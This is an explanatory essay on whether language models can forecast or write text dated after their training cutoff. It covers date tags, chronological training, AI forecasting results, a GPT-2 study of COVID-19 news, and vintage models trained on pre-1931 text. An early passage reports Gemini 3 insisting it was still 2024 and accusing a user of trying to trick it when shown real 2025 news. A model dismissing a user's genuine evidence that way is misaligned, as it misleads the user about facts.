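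Google's Gemini 3 has shown related behavior in its written reasoning. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model in November 2025, it kept answering that the year was still 2024, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post from the same month, describes how the model treated a factual draft as fiction, partly because it had been given the date 18 November 2025, which it described as part of an "imagined future".

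The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) collected more cases the following February. When asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini found real news pages but reasoned that they looked like "alternate reality or satire". It also considered treating 2026 as a fictional setting when asked about the year's most surprising events. It still nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

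Here a model mistook real text from after its cutoff for imagined text. These are scattered observations of one model, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers. But the model is far more capable than GPT-3.5, so greater ability alone had not removed the problem.

### Training in time order

Hubinger and colleagues thought developers could probably train models to generalise to later dates. One way is to train them on documents in date order. Like the model in the vault, a model trained this way would at each step have seen only earlier documents and would have to predict later ones.

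It is hard to choose how far apart in time the documents should be. If they follow one another closely, almost every prediction reaches only a short way ahead, and skill at predicting minutes or days ahead may not carry over to decades. If developers leave long gaps, the model has few examples to learn from. Twenty years of text split into five-year blocks would give it only three jumps.

Several groups have since trained models in this general way, usually for other reasons. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a model trained on text up to December 1999 and continues training it on later text, so that each version has no knowledge from after its date. The paper reports that the models did well on standard tests of language understanding, which don't involve future dates.

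Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, came closer to the original idea. They defined a task in which a model assigns probabilities to later texts using a dated history of earlier ones, and their models did better than strong models that did not account for time. *Time-R1* (2025) describes a model with a 2023 cutoff that its developers trained to predict when later events would happen. They used 7,000 real news articles from January to July 2024, then synthetic data for the next seven months. Predicting the date of an event is a much smaller task than writing the documents of that date, but the training does reward the model for predicting beyond its cutoff.

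### Date and source tags

Hubinger and colleagues also suggested tagging every training document with its true date and web address. A user could then ask for a page tagged 2031 from a reliable newspaper. The tags would appear at random points in the text, so a user could also open an empty tag and see which date the model fills in.

In the enrolment example, tags would remove the stories, because a story about 2031 that appeared in 2025 would carry a 2025 tag. Suppose 20 documents have a false 2031 tag and the model assigns a 0.1 per cent probability to the collection running through 2031. The share of matching documents that are genuine then rises from 2 to 33 per cent, or to 91 per cent if only one tag is false. But if the model assigns zero probability to later text, a 2031 tag can only be an error, however rare errors are.

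So the scheme works only if the model treats the tags as accurate and doesn't assume a fixed end date for the collection. Hubinger and colleagues therefore wanted developers to commit, as visibly as possible, to training only on genuine tags. Users could still put false tags in their prompts if the model had learned to predict its training data rather than every text that looks similar.

Developers have tried tags since then, mainly to make training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts a web address in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of training and leaves it out for the rest, so that the finished model also works without it. The training penalty ignores the tag, so the model never learns to predict tags, and a user couldn't have it fill in a blank one to find out what date it assigns to a text.

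*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses, quality labels and topic labels as tags on training text, and found that only the addresses sped up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) lists time as a kind of tag developers could use. It finds that some tags other than addresses also help, although addresses had the most consistent evidence until then. A tag that speeds up training doesn't necessarily make a model forecast when given a future date.

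Tags and time order may also work against each other. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), on how the organisation of training data affects the learning of new facts, points out that the year is much less useful for prediction when the data comes in order. If a stretch of training contains only documents from 2014, a 2014 tag doesn't help the model tell them apart. In shuffled data, the tag helps it predict which year's facts apply. If developers used both remedies, the model would therefore gain less from learning to use the tag that they want users to rely on.

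### More observations, or fewer contrary facts

A user can also add details to the prompt that fiction would be unlikely to have. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' post. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a prompt in which the book is online on several days, didn't first appear on 1 April, and has detailed reviews, press coverage and cryptographically signed endorsements. They thought adding such details would probably make confusion with fiction a minor problem in the long run.

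A good hoax can have such details too. Suppose that 90 per cent of real textbooks have reviews and 45 per cent of elaborate hoaxes do. A review then only doubles the odds that the textbook is real. If the model infers that the user is probably making everything up, it may treat even many consistent documents as fake, as Karpathy found with Gemini 3. A valid signature would be much stronger evidence, but nobody can get one for a book that doesn't exist. The user can leave the signatures out, although the model might detect that only the hard-to-fake details are missing.

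If the text includes too many unlikely details, the model may treat it as a prompt written by someone who wants a prediction. It may then continue with more of the prompt, because that is what such a person would probably write next.

The remaining proposal is to remove documents from the training data if they contain facts that make a request implausible. The bluntest version is to train only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026), for example, describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model may learn to predict the filter. If developers delete every document that calls alignment unsolved, hardly any of the remaining documents will discuss the question. A model trained on them may learn to avoid the subject too, which would not help a user who wants to read about the solution.

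### Asking for a forecast

Asking how likely an event is mostly removes the uncertainty about the author. Someone in the present can answer that question honestly, so the model doesn't have to infer whether it is continuing a story.

AI systems have become very good at such questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the latest comparison, Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters outscored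 a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

A weakness of the comparison with superforecasters, raised in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, is that the human forecasts on ForecastBench come from a single round in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. The contests with live human opponents avoid this problem and also show AI systems at or near the level of the best human forecasters.

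These results make it hard to blame dull or dated text about next year on ignorance of where things are heading. They are weaker evidence about 2050, because the questions mostly concern the coming weeks and months. The leading systems also search for recent news, so part of what they know isn't in the model. The systems may also be weaker on the kind of question that the 2022 plans depended on. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that when researchers tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

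A news report set in the future also has to commit to specific outcomes, and even an excellent forecaster would usually get some of them wrong. If a report mentions ten independent developments, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 per cent. The fair test is to generate many reports and count how often each outcome appears. If the model gives a party a 30 per cent chance of winning an election, that party should win in about 30 of every 100 reports.

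Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, ran an experiment close to this in 2023. ChatGPT's training data then stopped at September 2021, so they asked about 2022. Some prompts listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked who would win. Others gave the same list and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and hears the winner. They ran each prompt 100 times. With GPT-4, the right winner came up as follows:

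| Award | Direct question | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

GPT-4 seemed to predict award winners better in fiction than in direct answers, partly because it often answered the direct question with a refusal or several names. For Best Actor, it gave a single name in only 26 of the 100 direct trials, and 19 of those names (73 per cent) were right. Refusals don't explain the whole difference, since the scenes were also more accurate for Best Actress when refusals were excluded. A model can write a useful guess into a scene that it won't state when asked, so the direct question isn't always the better way to find out what it can predict.

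The scenes didn't show how confident a forecaster should have been, though. Giving Will Smith a 97 per cent chance would have been very bold with information from six months before the ceremony. A hundred scenes from the same model are closer to one guess repeated than to a hundred separate forecasts. Later information in the training data would also produce scores like these, although GPT-4 failed control questions about basketball results, lottery numbers and box-office takings.

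The choice of speaker affected the inflation figures. When the scene had an unnamed economist read the monthly figures to students, they were mostly wrong. When Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, gave them in a speech, they varied widely, but on average they were close to the inflation that consumers told the University of Michigan they expected, and further from the actual rate. Powell's figures became less accurate when Pham and Cunningham added Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the prompt, even though it was a true and relevant fact about 2022.

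## Pandemic news from a model that had never read of the pandemic

Predictions of award winners and inflation rates are easy to check because the right answer is a name or a number. A whole document is harder to check because it needs a real one, written under the same heading, to compare it with. In *The COVID That Wasn't*, Hamilton and Piper (2022) took 5,082 articles about COVID-19 that CBC News, the Canadian public broadcaster, published between 23 January and 5 May 2020. They then had a model with no knowledge of the pandemic write its own article under each headline.

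This is a rare direct test because the pandemic came after the model's training cutoff, and each generated article can be compared with a journalist's article that has the same headline.

### How the model learned to write for CBC

The model was the medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Counterfactual Thinking* (Hamilton, 2023), a master's thesis that reprints the study, dates GPT-2's training data to 2017. CBC was the 21st most common source in that data. Without further training, GPT-2 could begin an article in CBC's style and drift into that of CNN or the BBC, so Hamilton and Piper trained it on 1,368 CBC articles from before the pandemic, about 900,000 words.

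Each training article had three labelled fields: the title, a description (the subheadline) and the text. To produce a pandemic article, the researchers filled in the first two fields from a real CBC article and had the model write 750 tokens for the third. Every document the model had seen in this format was a real CBC article, so the format left little doubt that a journalist, rather than a novelist, was writing.

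None of the prompt's fields held a date, so the model could continue the text as a CBC journalist of the 2010s who had just heard about a new virus. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of setting a counterfactual present.

The researchers generated three versions of every article. The first used only the headline and subheadline. The second added a description of COVID-19 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) website in May 2020. The third used the CDC's description from around the date of the real article.

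One of the headlines was "Quebec travel agencies feel the heat as local travellers cancel flights to China". CBC's article begins with a woman who "has dreamed of heading to Thailand with her partner for years" but now has to consider her five-month-old baby and an outbreak in the region. The generated article repeats the headline almost word for word and continues, "China remains the most dangerous place on Earth for travellers".

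Other generated articles make less sense. Given a headline about Air Canada suspending flights to Beijing and Shanghai, GPT-2 wrote that a Toronto processing plant for large appliances had grounded the planes. GPT-2 was a weak model by present standards, and some of the differences between its articles and CBC's are mistakes of this kind.

### The size of the differences

Hamilton and Piper measured tone with VADER, a program that scores each sentence from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). They adjusted it for the pandemic because a "positive" test was bad news. A second program counted the names of people, organisations and geopolitical entities such as countries.

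They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The last column of the table converts *d* into a probability, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Generated articles compared with CBC's | Cohen's *d* | Chance that a random generated article scores lower than a random real one |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, ordinary news from 2010 to 2019 | 0.06 | 48% |
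| Tone, pandemic news, headline and subheadline only | −0.12 | 53% |
| Tone, pandemic news, with the CDC's description from the time | −0.28 | 58% |
| Mentions of geopolitical entities, pandemic news, with the same description | −0.63 | 67% |

The generated articles are described in the paper's abstract as considerably more negative than CBC's, though the difference in tone is small, and especially small when the model had only the headline and subheadline. The two differed much more in how often they mentioned countries and other places. CBC named many in the first weeks and far fewer after February, while the model named few throughout. CBC also referred more often to individual people.

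CBC's coverage was negative on average until early March and then increasingly positive. The generated articles followed a similar trend but were more negative overall. Their tone matched CBC's less closely than it did on ordinary news, with a correlation of at most 0.28 compared with 0.57. Part of this drop may come from the narrower subject, since tone is easier to match when the headlines range from charity bicycle rides to crimes.

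The emotionally charged words that most distinguished the generated articles from CBC's were "flu", "strain" and "infected", in that order. For CBC's articles, they were "crisis", "care" and "cancelled". The generated articles were about the disease, while CBC also covered its effects on daily life.

The paper's remaining measure, "focus", is the number of different names in an article divided by the article's length. It is difficult to interpret because the paper says a high value means that an article discusses fewer names at greater length, but under the formula such an article would have a low value.

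### What the headlines gave away

CBC's headlines gave the model the news that a new coronavirus was spreading between people, that airlines had stopped flying to China and, later, that cases had reached northern Saskatchewan, so it did not have to predict the pandemic. Under the headline about transmission between people, both articles report that cases had more than tripled. That figure can't have been in GPT-2's training data, so it probably came from the subheadline.

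The headlines also reflected choices CBC's editors had already made about which events deserved an article and how to sum them up. Hamilton and Piper note that the headlines became more positive over the period. This alone could have made the generated articles more positive, so the shared trend is poor evidence that the model predicted how coverage would develop.

An invented headline might have worked just as well. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) finds that the models in AI forecasting systems that search for news can't reliably distinguish invented news from real news published after their cutoff. One fabricated article among about 22 retrieved passages reversed the forecast in 39 to 46 per cent of cases. A plausible article about northern Saskatchewan therefore shows that a model can elaborate on news it is given, which is much easier than predicting the news.

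The CDC descriptions revealed even more. In the second version, an article from January was paired with a description from May, after four months of discoveries about the virus. Yet the extra information made the model's articles less like CBC's, much as a true fact about Ukraine made the inflation figures in Pham and Cunningham's experiment less accurate. One likely reason is that a health agency's description is full of medical language, which the model then continued. The descriptions were also in a fourth field, which the training articles didn't have.

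The paper claims that the model described the pandemic in more medical terms than CBC did. The prompt may have caused part of this difference, because the published figures for geopolitical mentions and vocabulary come from the version with the CDC's description. However, the paper notes that the other versions also treated COVID-19 as a flu.

A test can remove this help by giving the model only a date and a topic. *Time-R1* did this, asking its model for three news headlines with short abstracts, written from the perspective of the given date. The model then has to supply the events as well as the wording. However, its stories no longer have exact counterparts in real news, so the comparison is looser.

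### Journalists' choices or a failed prediction

Hamilton and Piper treat the model's output as a baseline for how the news could have looked, and read its differences from CBC's coverage as signs of choices CBC made. They suggest that CBC's positive tone may reflect a "rally-around-the-flag" effect, in which national debate becomes more favourable to the government during a crisis. In McGill University's *What AI-generated COVID news tells us that journalists don't* (2022), Piper said that this positivity played down public fear. Hamilton added that they weren't claiming the AI was unbiased.

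The same differences could also be the model's errors. GPT-2 had no information about the pandemic's lockdowns, school closures or emergency payments, and it wrongly described the disease as a kind of flu. The researchers think this mistake probably explains most of the differences in vocabulary. A journalist who mentioned "isolation" in April 2020 may just have been reporting what people were doing.

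Even the difference in tone could have a simpler cause than a wish to reassure the public. VADER scores "care" and "support" as positive words, and CBC used both far more than the model did. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the word "care" would raise the score of a report on deaths in long-term care homes.

The two readings are compatible. If CBC's journalists did soften their coverage, the generated articles might show what unsoftened coverage would have looked like, but they would still fail as predictions of what the journalists wrote. Researchers knew about the rally effect before 2020, so a better predictor could have allowed for it. The baseline reading needs evidence that editorial choices caused the gap between the generated and published articles.

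Hamilton and Piper's best evidence for their reading comes from running the same model on ordinary news, using 5,077 CBC articles from 2010 to 2019. The model's text was slightly more positive than CBC's, so its negative tone about COVID-19 isn't a general tendency.

But the check can't separate what was special about the pandemic from what happens whenever the model writes about something new. It used prompts without a CDC description, while the largest differences come from prompts that had one. The paper also gives no separate control figure for geopolitical mentions, the largest effect it reports. And most of the control articles date from before GPT-2's training data ended, so that data already covered many of the people and events in them.

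The paper doesn't compare the model's articles with CBC's coverage of ordinary news from after the cutoff, or of a foreign disaster. If the model also got the tone of court reports and hockey results from 2020 wrong, the gap would have little to do with the pandemic. The Australian bushfires that winter would be another useful test, because CBC had less reason to reassure Canadians about them. If the model's articles were too negative there as well, it probably exaggerates bad news that wasn't in its training data.

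Hamilton's thesis argues that a simulation can be useful when it fails to match reality, because the mismatch may show that something is missing from it. Hamilton imagines two simulations of misinformation on Twitter, one with organised groups spreading it and one without. If only the first resembles the real Twitter, such groups probably matter. Hamilton doesn't apply this test to the pandemic study, which has only the equivalent of the second simulation. Another model, trained further on how CBC covered earlier national emergencies, could show whether adding a habit of reassurance makes the simulated coverage match the real coverage.

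### Stronger models on later news

Several later studies have used similar designs with stronger models, but on general news rather than one unforeseen crisis. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, tested six base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They gave each model the headline and first three words of New York Times articles from October 2023 to January 2024, after the models' release. A classifier labelled 10.8 per cent of the real openings as fearful, compared with 8.3 to 9.3 per cent of the generated ones. The models also wrote joyful openings more often than the journalists.

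These models therefore differed from journalists in roughly the opposite direction from GPT-2 when it wrote about the pandemic. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, also finds that studies disagree about whether AI text is more positive or more negative than human text. Researchers therefore can't subtract a consistent bias in tone to reveal the journalists' choices.

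Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues also point out a problem with the design. Journalists write the opening of an article from the facts they have gathered, whereas the model has only the headline. A person with only the headline would also have to repeat it or make something up, as GPT-2 did with the Quebec travel agencies. The fairest comparison would be with people who write from the headline alone, but the researchers considered this too expensive. Part of any gap therefore comes from missing information rather than from the journalists' choices or the model's skill.

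Some differences between models and journalists remain even when the models are given the facts. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Llama 4 model rewrite real Danish news articles from 2022 in the style of particular outlets. The models used significantly fewer names and far fewer numbers than the journalists. The study did not test later events, but models may leave out names in general, which makes the pandemic result on geopolitical entities harder to attribute to CBC.

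Fang, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Bias of AI-Generated Content*, used almost the same design as the pandemic study but interpreted the results the opposite way. They gave seven models 8,629 headlines from the New York Times and Reuters, from a period chosen to fall after the models' training data. They treated the real articles as the standard and any departure from them as bias in the model. One measure was the percentage of an article's gendered words that were female. On this measure, a larger version of GPT-2 than the one that wrote the pandemic news differed from the real articles by an average of 32 percentage points, GPT-3 by 17 and ChatGPT by 15.

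If stronger models come this much closer to real news, much of GPT-2's gap on the pandemic may also have been due to the model's weakness. But the newest assistants wouldn't necessarily make better baselines. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, had nine models write articles from journalists' summaries and compared the articles' political slant with that of the originals. Models trained to follow instructions showed a consistent slant, while base models behaved quite differently. A chatbot's version of the pandemic would therefore reflect its developers' choices as well as the journalists'. A better baseline would be a strong base model whose training data stop in 2019, perhaps one of the vintage models that researchers now train only on text from before a chosen date.

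## Models trained only on old text, asked about what came next

If a model's training data stop in 1930, researchers can ask it for text from a later year that has already passed and check the result against what people wrote then. For example, they can ask for a newspaper report from 1950 and compare it with real newspapers from that year. They can't yet do this for a post from 2050.

The AI researcher Owain Evans calls models trained only on old text *vintage*. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 is a poor substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For example, a modern model playing an investor in 1930 might advise against investing in airship companies because its training data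 cover the Hindenburg disaster of 1937, even if its answer never mentions it.

### Building a model from old books

Talkie was the largest vintage model its developers knew of when they released it in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training text as 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The developers stopped at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are in the public domain in the United States.

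All of this text was first printed on paper, so software had to transcribe it from scans, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). In a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City came out as the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary OCR text reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained with the same computing power on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer OCR systems that use AI models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts into text that is meant to contain only old ones.

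TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cutoff, 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, going through the text about two and a half times. Almost 98 per cent of the tokens came from books in Harvard's library. Modern developers have trillions of tokens to work with.

Turning a vintage base model into a chatbot is also hard because the usual training examples are modern conversations. Levine and colleagues made their first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and similar works. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge Talkie's answers, and they concede that this gave Talkie some modern habits. A smaller version answered in listicles after this stage. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting every answer in their training examples to words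 from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

Other vintage models cover other periods. Ranke-4B, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. ChronoGPT has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT has twelve with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. The models with recent cutoffs are useful for testing a forecasting method on past events whose outcomes are not in the training data. Kocur's own models are much smaller and are trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918.

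### How later knowledge gets in

*Leakage* occurs when a model or test includes knowledge from after its intended cutoff date. Talkie, the vintage model from Levine and colleagues, has this problem, although they describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

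Later text can get into the training data when a modern editor has added an introduction to an old book or a library catalogue gives the wrong date. Luo and colleagues found a less obvious cause, a catalogue that dated later volumes of a series to the year the series began. An early version of TypewriterLM correctly described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they traced the answer to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which the catalogue dated to 1789. Much later volumes had therefore passed a filter meant to stop at 1913. The model had similarly picked up the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882.

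Searching for modern words catches many such documents, but it also produces many false alarms, as Kocur's audit shows. For example, "Stalin" was a surname in the Polish press of 1914, and OCR software had turned the year 1289 into 1989. The dates in the archive's records flagged none of 13 modern scans. Kocur estimates that later text remaining from one of the two sources makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the training corpus. If 0.04 per cent of Talkie's training text were modern, that would be about 100 million tokens, or a thousand books of 100,000 tokens each.

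Luo and colleagues asked the finished models about 1,744 historical events to look for leaks. Under their strict standard, an answer passed only if it gave the right year and correct information that wasn't in the question. The chat version of Talkie passed for 34.5 per cent of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 events after it. One chat version of TypewriterLM passed for 6.2 per cent of events before the cutoff and 0.1 per cent, or about one event, after it.

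These figures are encouraging but don't rule out substantial leakage. TypewriterLM failed on 94 per cent of the events its training text could legitimately have covered, so it would probably fail on most leaked events too. The results also vary between runs. Talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933 in an earlier run, although the final run recorded no leak under the strict standard.

### Surprise in bits per byte

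Some of the first tests of these models used bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For example, the headline "Men walk on the Moon" is 20 bytes long. The probabilities in this example are all invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Word | Probability from a vintage model | Bits | Probability from a modern model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 in 512 | 9 | 1 in 512 | 9 |
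| walk | 1 in 256 | 8 | 1 in 256 | 8 |
| on | 1 in 4 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| the | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Moon | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| Total | | 30 | | 23 |

Encoding the 20-byte headline takes 30 bits with the vintage model (30 / 20 = 1.5 bits per byte) and 23 bits with the modern model (23 / 20 = 1.15). The whole difference comes from one word. Most of the bits in both columns come from the difficulty of guessing how any headline will begin, which has nothing to do with space travel.

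Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", measured how surprising each was to Talkie, and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose after Talkie's 1930 training cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. The prompt asked what the model thought about an event, and they scored the description and the year that followed. They included Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. Its surprise stayed nearly flat across the centuries and fell slightly for recent decades, while the vintage models' surprise rose around their cutoffs. The table gives their averages in bits per byte, and the last column converts the difference into extra bits for a 100-byte description.

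| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Extra bits per 100 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 31 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 58 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 37 |
| Talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 36 |

For Talkie, 47 extra bits make a typical later description more than 100 trillion times less probable than an earlier one of the same length. Llama's rise after its own cutoff is proportionally as large, although it was measured on only 38 events. The jump therefore seems to happen at any model's cutoff, not just in models trained on old books. *Mind the Gap* (2021) had already found that ordinary language models predict text worse the further it comes after their training period, and that making the models bigger doesn't solve this on its own.

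### What the surprise curves leave open

A forecaster who predicted an event perfectly might still find a description of it surprising, because the description uses words that didn't exist when the forecast was made. These curves are therefore not a reliable record of how far ahead a model can predict.

Kocur measured this effect by placing words from before and after 1918 in matching sentences. The largest Polish model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for the later words than for the earlier ones, a gap that modern Polish models didn't show. Talkie's average rises by only 0.47 bits per byte after its cutoff. If new words added as many bits per byte for Talkie as for Kocur's model, they would explain the whole rise by making up just 15 per cent of the descriptions. The comparison is rough because it spans two languages and two very different models, but it shows that the events themselves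 might account for little of the rise.

The year causes a similar but smaller problem. The string "1969" is rare in books printed before 1913, so a late date raises the measured surprise in Luo and colleagues' test, whatever the event.

Real foresight, by contrast, would change bits per byte very little. Suppose one forecaster in 1930 gives a later event a 1-in-10 chance and another gives it 1 in 1,000. The first is far better informed, but the difference is less than seven bits. Over a 100-byte description, that is 0.07 bits per byte, about a seventh of Talkie's rise.

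The timing of the rise is also hard to interpret. In Luo and colleagues' test, surprise began to increase for events shortly before the cutoffs, which required no foresight. One likely reason is that events from those last few years appear in few of the books in the training data. Talkie's surprise increased most for the 1950s and 1960s. This could mean that it could partly predict the course of the 1930s and 1940s, but it also has leaked knowledge of those decades, which would have the same effect. The later plateau may only mean that by 1970 the model's training text no longer helped it predict events.

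A better test would pair each true event with a false one that differs little in vocabulary or date, such as a civil war breaking out in Spain in 1936 and one breaking out in Portugal that year. If the false events are equally plausible to someone without later knowledge, a model with no foresight and no leaked knowledge should choose the true version about half the time. It would be very unlikely to choose correctly in 550 of 1,000 pairs by luck.

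Even then, the test would show only that a model can recognise a true event. To write a report from 1936, the model has to come up with the event and write as a journalist of 1936 would, rather than as a novelist of 1900 imagining that year.

### Steamships in 2026

People have also asked Talkie about the future directly. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* includes output describing a Europe of a billion people, covered in iron railroads, with steamships that take ten days between London and New York. The output also includes the prediction that "winter will be passed in Paris, and the summer in London."

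Asked about a second world war, Talkie wrote that none was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." It also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe and possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. Both conflicts happened: Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy took part in the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941. Talkie may not have been predicting them, though, because newspapers of the 1920s had already covered both rivalries, and the model may have used leaked knowledge of later events.

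Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports a different answer to another user, in which Talkie predicts a world war in 1936, everyday transport by flying machine, and a sun that has stopped shining by 1999. Talkie also calls talking pictures overrated and says they will never replace silent films. These are single answers, so they can't show what probability the model assigns to a war.

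Some of this resembles what people wrote at the time. In the late 1920s, when dozens of governments signed a pact renouncing war, it was common to hope that nations had had enough of it. People also commonly imagined the future as more of the latest technology. But the steamships are out of date even for 1930, when the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five days. A well-informed person of 1930 is unlikely to have predicted that the crossing would take twice as long a century later.

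A possible explanation is that 1930 is Talkie's cutoff, not the date of its typical document. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) makes the same point about the model. Much of a vintage model's training text can be far older than its cutoff. TypewriterLM's, for example, comes mostly from the nineteenth century. Landymore reports that Duvenaud, one of Talkie's developers, said on social media that the model doesn't seem able to work out its own cutoff date. A question about 2026 doesn't indicate when the person answering it is alive, so the answer again comes from a mixture of possible writers, here spanning more than a century, and the model may answer as one from 1870 would.

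Future dates also occur in very different kinds of old text. Kocur's audit found a comic story from 1905 set in 1953, a loan from 1908 with repayments until 1968, and a canal law from 1911 with estimates starting in 1923. A prompt in the style of a loan contract would presumably produce a much more sober description of 1953 than one in the style of a magazine story. As far as published examples show, nobody has tested this or compared Talkie's predictions with a collection of real forecasts from the 1920s.

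We also shouldn't treat the chatbot's opinions as those of people in 1930. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people interact with either Talkie or a modern model, and those who used Talkie became less inclined to think that people were more moral in the past. But the researchers stress that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in its period believed. One reason is that elites wrote much of what survives, as psychologists who want to use these models for research warn in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*. Talkie can also be wrong about its own time. According to Highload's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, it named Hermann Josef von Hitler, born in 1870, as the leader of the Nazi party.

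### The test that is still missing

All these examples are predictions made from the past. A user asks about 2026, and the model answers as somebody who lives before then. The request for a post from 2050 is different because the text has to come from the later date. The equivalent for Talkie would be to continue a page headed with a newspaper's name and a date in 1950.

No published study seems to have compared such pages from a vintage model with the real ones. Luo and colleagues list this kind of generative forecasting of the past among the possible future uses of vintage models. Levine and colleagues plan to measure further how forecasts get worse over time and better with model size. The closest existing work is by Li and Flanigan, whose models generate a year's research abstracts from those of all earlier years, but they use recent papers and a gap of one year.

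In such a test, the researcher could prompt the model with a newspaper's name, date and section, but no headline, since the headlines revealed so much in the pandemic study. The model would write several hundred reports for each of four years: 1925, 1935, 1940 and 1950. The 1925 reports would show how well it does when it doesn't need to predict anything, provided that the real reports from that year were kept out of its training data.

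The researcher then compares each batch with three collections: real reports from the date in the prompt, real reports from 1930, and pre-1931 writing that imagined the later date. If the model writes what people at that date would have written, its 1950 reports should be closest to the real reports from 1950. If it ignores the date, they will look like reports from 1930 with a new heading. If it treats the date as a sign of fiction, they will resemble pre-1931 stories about the future.

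Part of this needs no generated text and could be done with existing models. The researcher would give the model a real report from 1950 twice, once under its true date and once under a date in 1925, and measure the probability it assigns to the report's text, excluding the date. If the probability is higher under the true date, the model has learned something about how newspapers were changing. Ranke-4B would also be useful because its versions have different training cutoffs. The version trained on text up to 1946 should assign the 1950 report a higher probability than the version trained up to 1913, and the size of the gap would show how much the extra decades help.

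Leakage would still be a serious problem for both versions of the test, because a few leaked newspapers from 1950 could produce the result that counts as success. Researchers could reduce this risk by leaving out reports on any subject the model can already answer questions about.

### Relativity from a library that ends in 1911

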